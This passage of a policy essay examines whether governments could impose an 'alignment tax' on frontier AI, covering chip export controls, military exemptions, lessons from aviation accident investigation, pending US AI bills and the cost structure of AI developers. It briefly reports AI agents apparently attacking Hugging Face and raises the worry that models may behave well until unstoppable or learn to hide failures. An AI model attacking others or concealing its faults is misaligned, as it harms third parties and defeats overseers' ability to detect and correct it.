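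Hardware controls have gaps too. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell below the limit. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, has been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Members of both parties in Congress want tighter controls.

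A limit based on the size of a cluster also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 1.5 to 10 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips today, an equally capable model in four years would need nearly 20,000 of the same chips with a factor of 1.5, about 1,200 with a factor of 3, and ten with a factor of 10.

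Control over chips could therefore let governments enforce an alignment tax on the most advanced models, but perhaps only for a few years after each capability first appears. That could still be enough if developers use the time to find cheaper safety methods or better defences. To judge whether chip controls would work, governments could check how many of a sample of exported chips are where the buyers said they would be.

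### Military exemptions

Governments often exempt their own armed forces from the safety rules they impose on companies. The US Navy's reactors don't need NRC licences, because an organization run jointly by the Navy and the Energy Department designs them and regulates their safety. The FAA doesn't certify military aircraft either. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

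An exemption from civilian rules doesn't have to mean less safety. In 1963 the submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people on board, and the Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a demanding program of checks on the parts that keep water out and allow a submarine to surface. The Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which it hadn't certified under the program. The Navy had a strong reason to pay for this, because a submarine that sinks by accident can't fight. Armed forces should want reliable AI for the same reason.

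Governments are less likely to accept a weaker AI system. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, when officials saw little military value in them, and a 1972 treaty banned such weapons worldwide. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program. Governments would be similarly tempted to cheat on a treaty that limited AI capabilities, and they value AI far more than they valued biological weapons.

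A military exemption could also be harder to limit for AI than it was for reactors. The Navy and electric utilities use different reactors, so the Navy's exemption doesn't help a utility avoid NRC rules. An AI company, however, can sell the same model to an army and to the public. If a law exempted only military use, the company would still have to follow civilian rules during training. If it exempted any model trained for a military customer, every frontier developer would have a reason to seek a military customer. The wording of the first binding laws should show which kind governments want.

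### Learning from accidents

Higgins writes in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began. The deadliest accident, a collision between two Boeing 747s on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people, about 0.3 percent of that total. No crash was large enough to prevent the industry from investigating it and making later flights safer. Macrae argues that crash investigators, who have worked independently since 1912, are a good model for AI.

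This method fails if the first serious AI accident is a catastrophe that society can't recover from. Some people who worry about misaligned AI expect that, because a capable system might behave well until it could no longer be stopped.

The incidents of 2026 are some evidence for a more gradual path. OpenAI concluded that its own AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The incidents that developers had disclosed by early November had caused neither widespread deaths nor more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

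Politicians have responded, though not yet with a costly rule. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that leading House Democrats have asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity prices, so the result may overstate concern about AI safety.

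The proposals vary greatly in how much they would demand:

- Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would give developers a legal duty of care.
- Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework that would require federal approval before the release of high-risk systems.
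- Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a model. According to Baker Botts, officials could do this only if they could foresee that the model might soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people.

Anthropic's bill would let officials act before a disaster, but they would have to persuade a judge that one was coming. Without good tests, that could be very hard. President Trump can also veto any of these bills, and most would need 60 votes in the Senate.

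Minor incidents can draw attention to AI before a catastrophe, but whether they can sustain a large alignment tax is unknown. Their value as warnings also depends on whether small failures have the same causes as large ones. If developers can explain each incident, fix the cause and see fewer failures of that kind in later models, AI safety can improve much as aviation safety did. But if models only become better at hiding the problem, a fall in reported incidents would be misleading.

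### What makes AI easier to regulate

AI has some advantages over the five industries, including the small number of companies that rules would need to cover. OSHA's chemical safety standard covered almost 25,000 workplaces, whereas the lawmakers' request for incident reports went to five companies. Anthropic's proposed framework, as Baker Botts describes it, would cover a company only if it makes very large models and also passes one of two financial thresholds: yearly AI revenue above $500 million, or a yearly research budget above $1 billion. A government could afford to put several inspectors in each of these companies, as the NRC does at reactors.

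Guha and colleagues warn that the number of developers needing licences may not stay small, because smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. They also warn that licensing favours established companies, which can pay for compliance more easily. Fewer competitors would make an alignment tax easier to coordinate, but customers might pay higher prices.

Fast growth also makes costs easier to bear. Cunningham and colleagues report that the revenue of leading AI developers has roughly tripled each year. At that rate, a fixed safety cost equal to 30 percent of revenue this year would be 10 percent next year and about 3 percent the year after. For American utilities in the 1970s, by contrast, reactors became more expensive just as growth in electricity demand slowed. But AI developers rely heavily on investors, who might provide less money if a capability penalty lowered their expectations.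 The safety cost could also grow along with the models.

A developer can spread the cost of safety training and testing over an unusually large number of customers. If a model has 500 million users, $1 billion of safety work costs $2 per user. The same amount spent on trials of a drug taken by 100,000 patients costs $10,000 per patient. This advantage doesn't apply to safety measures that make every answer more expensive.

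Fixing a defect can also be much cheaper in AI than in other industries. Mechanics have to replace Takata's defective air bags one car at a time, while a developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every customer in a day. Developers can't replace open-weight models this way, because people who have downloaded a copy can keep using it.
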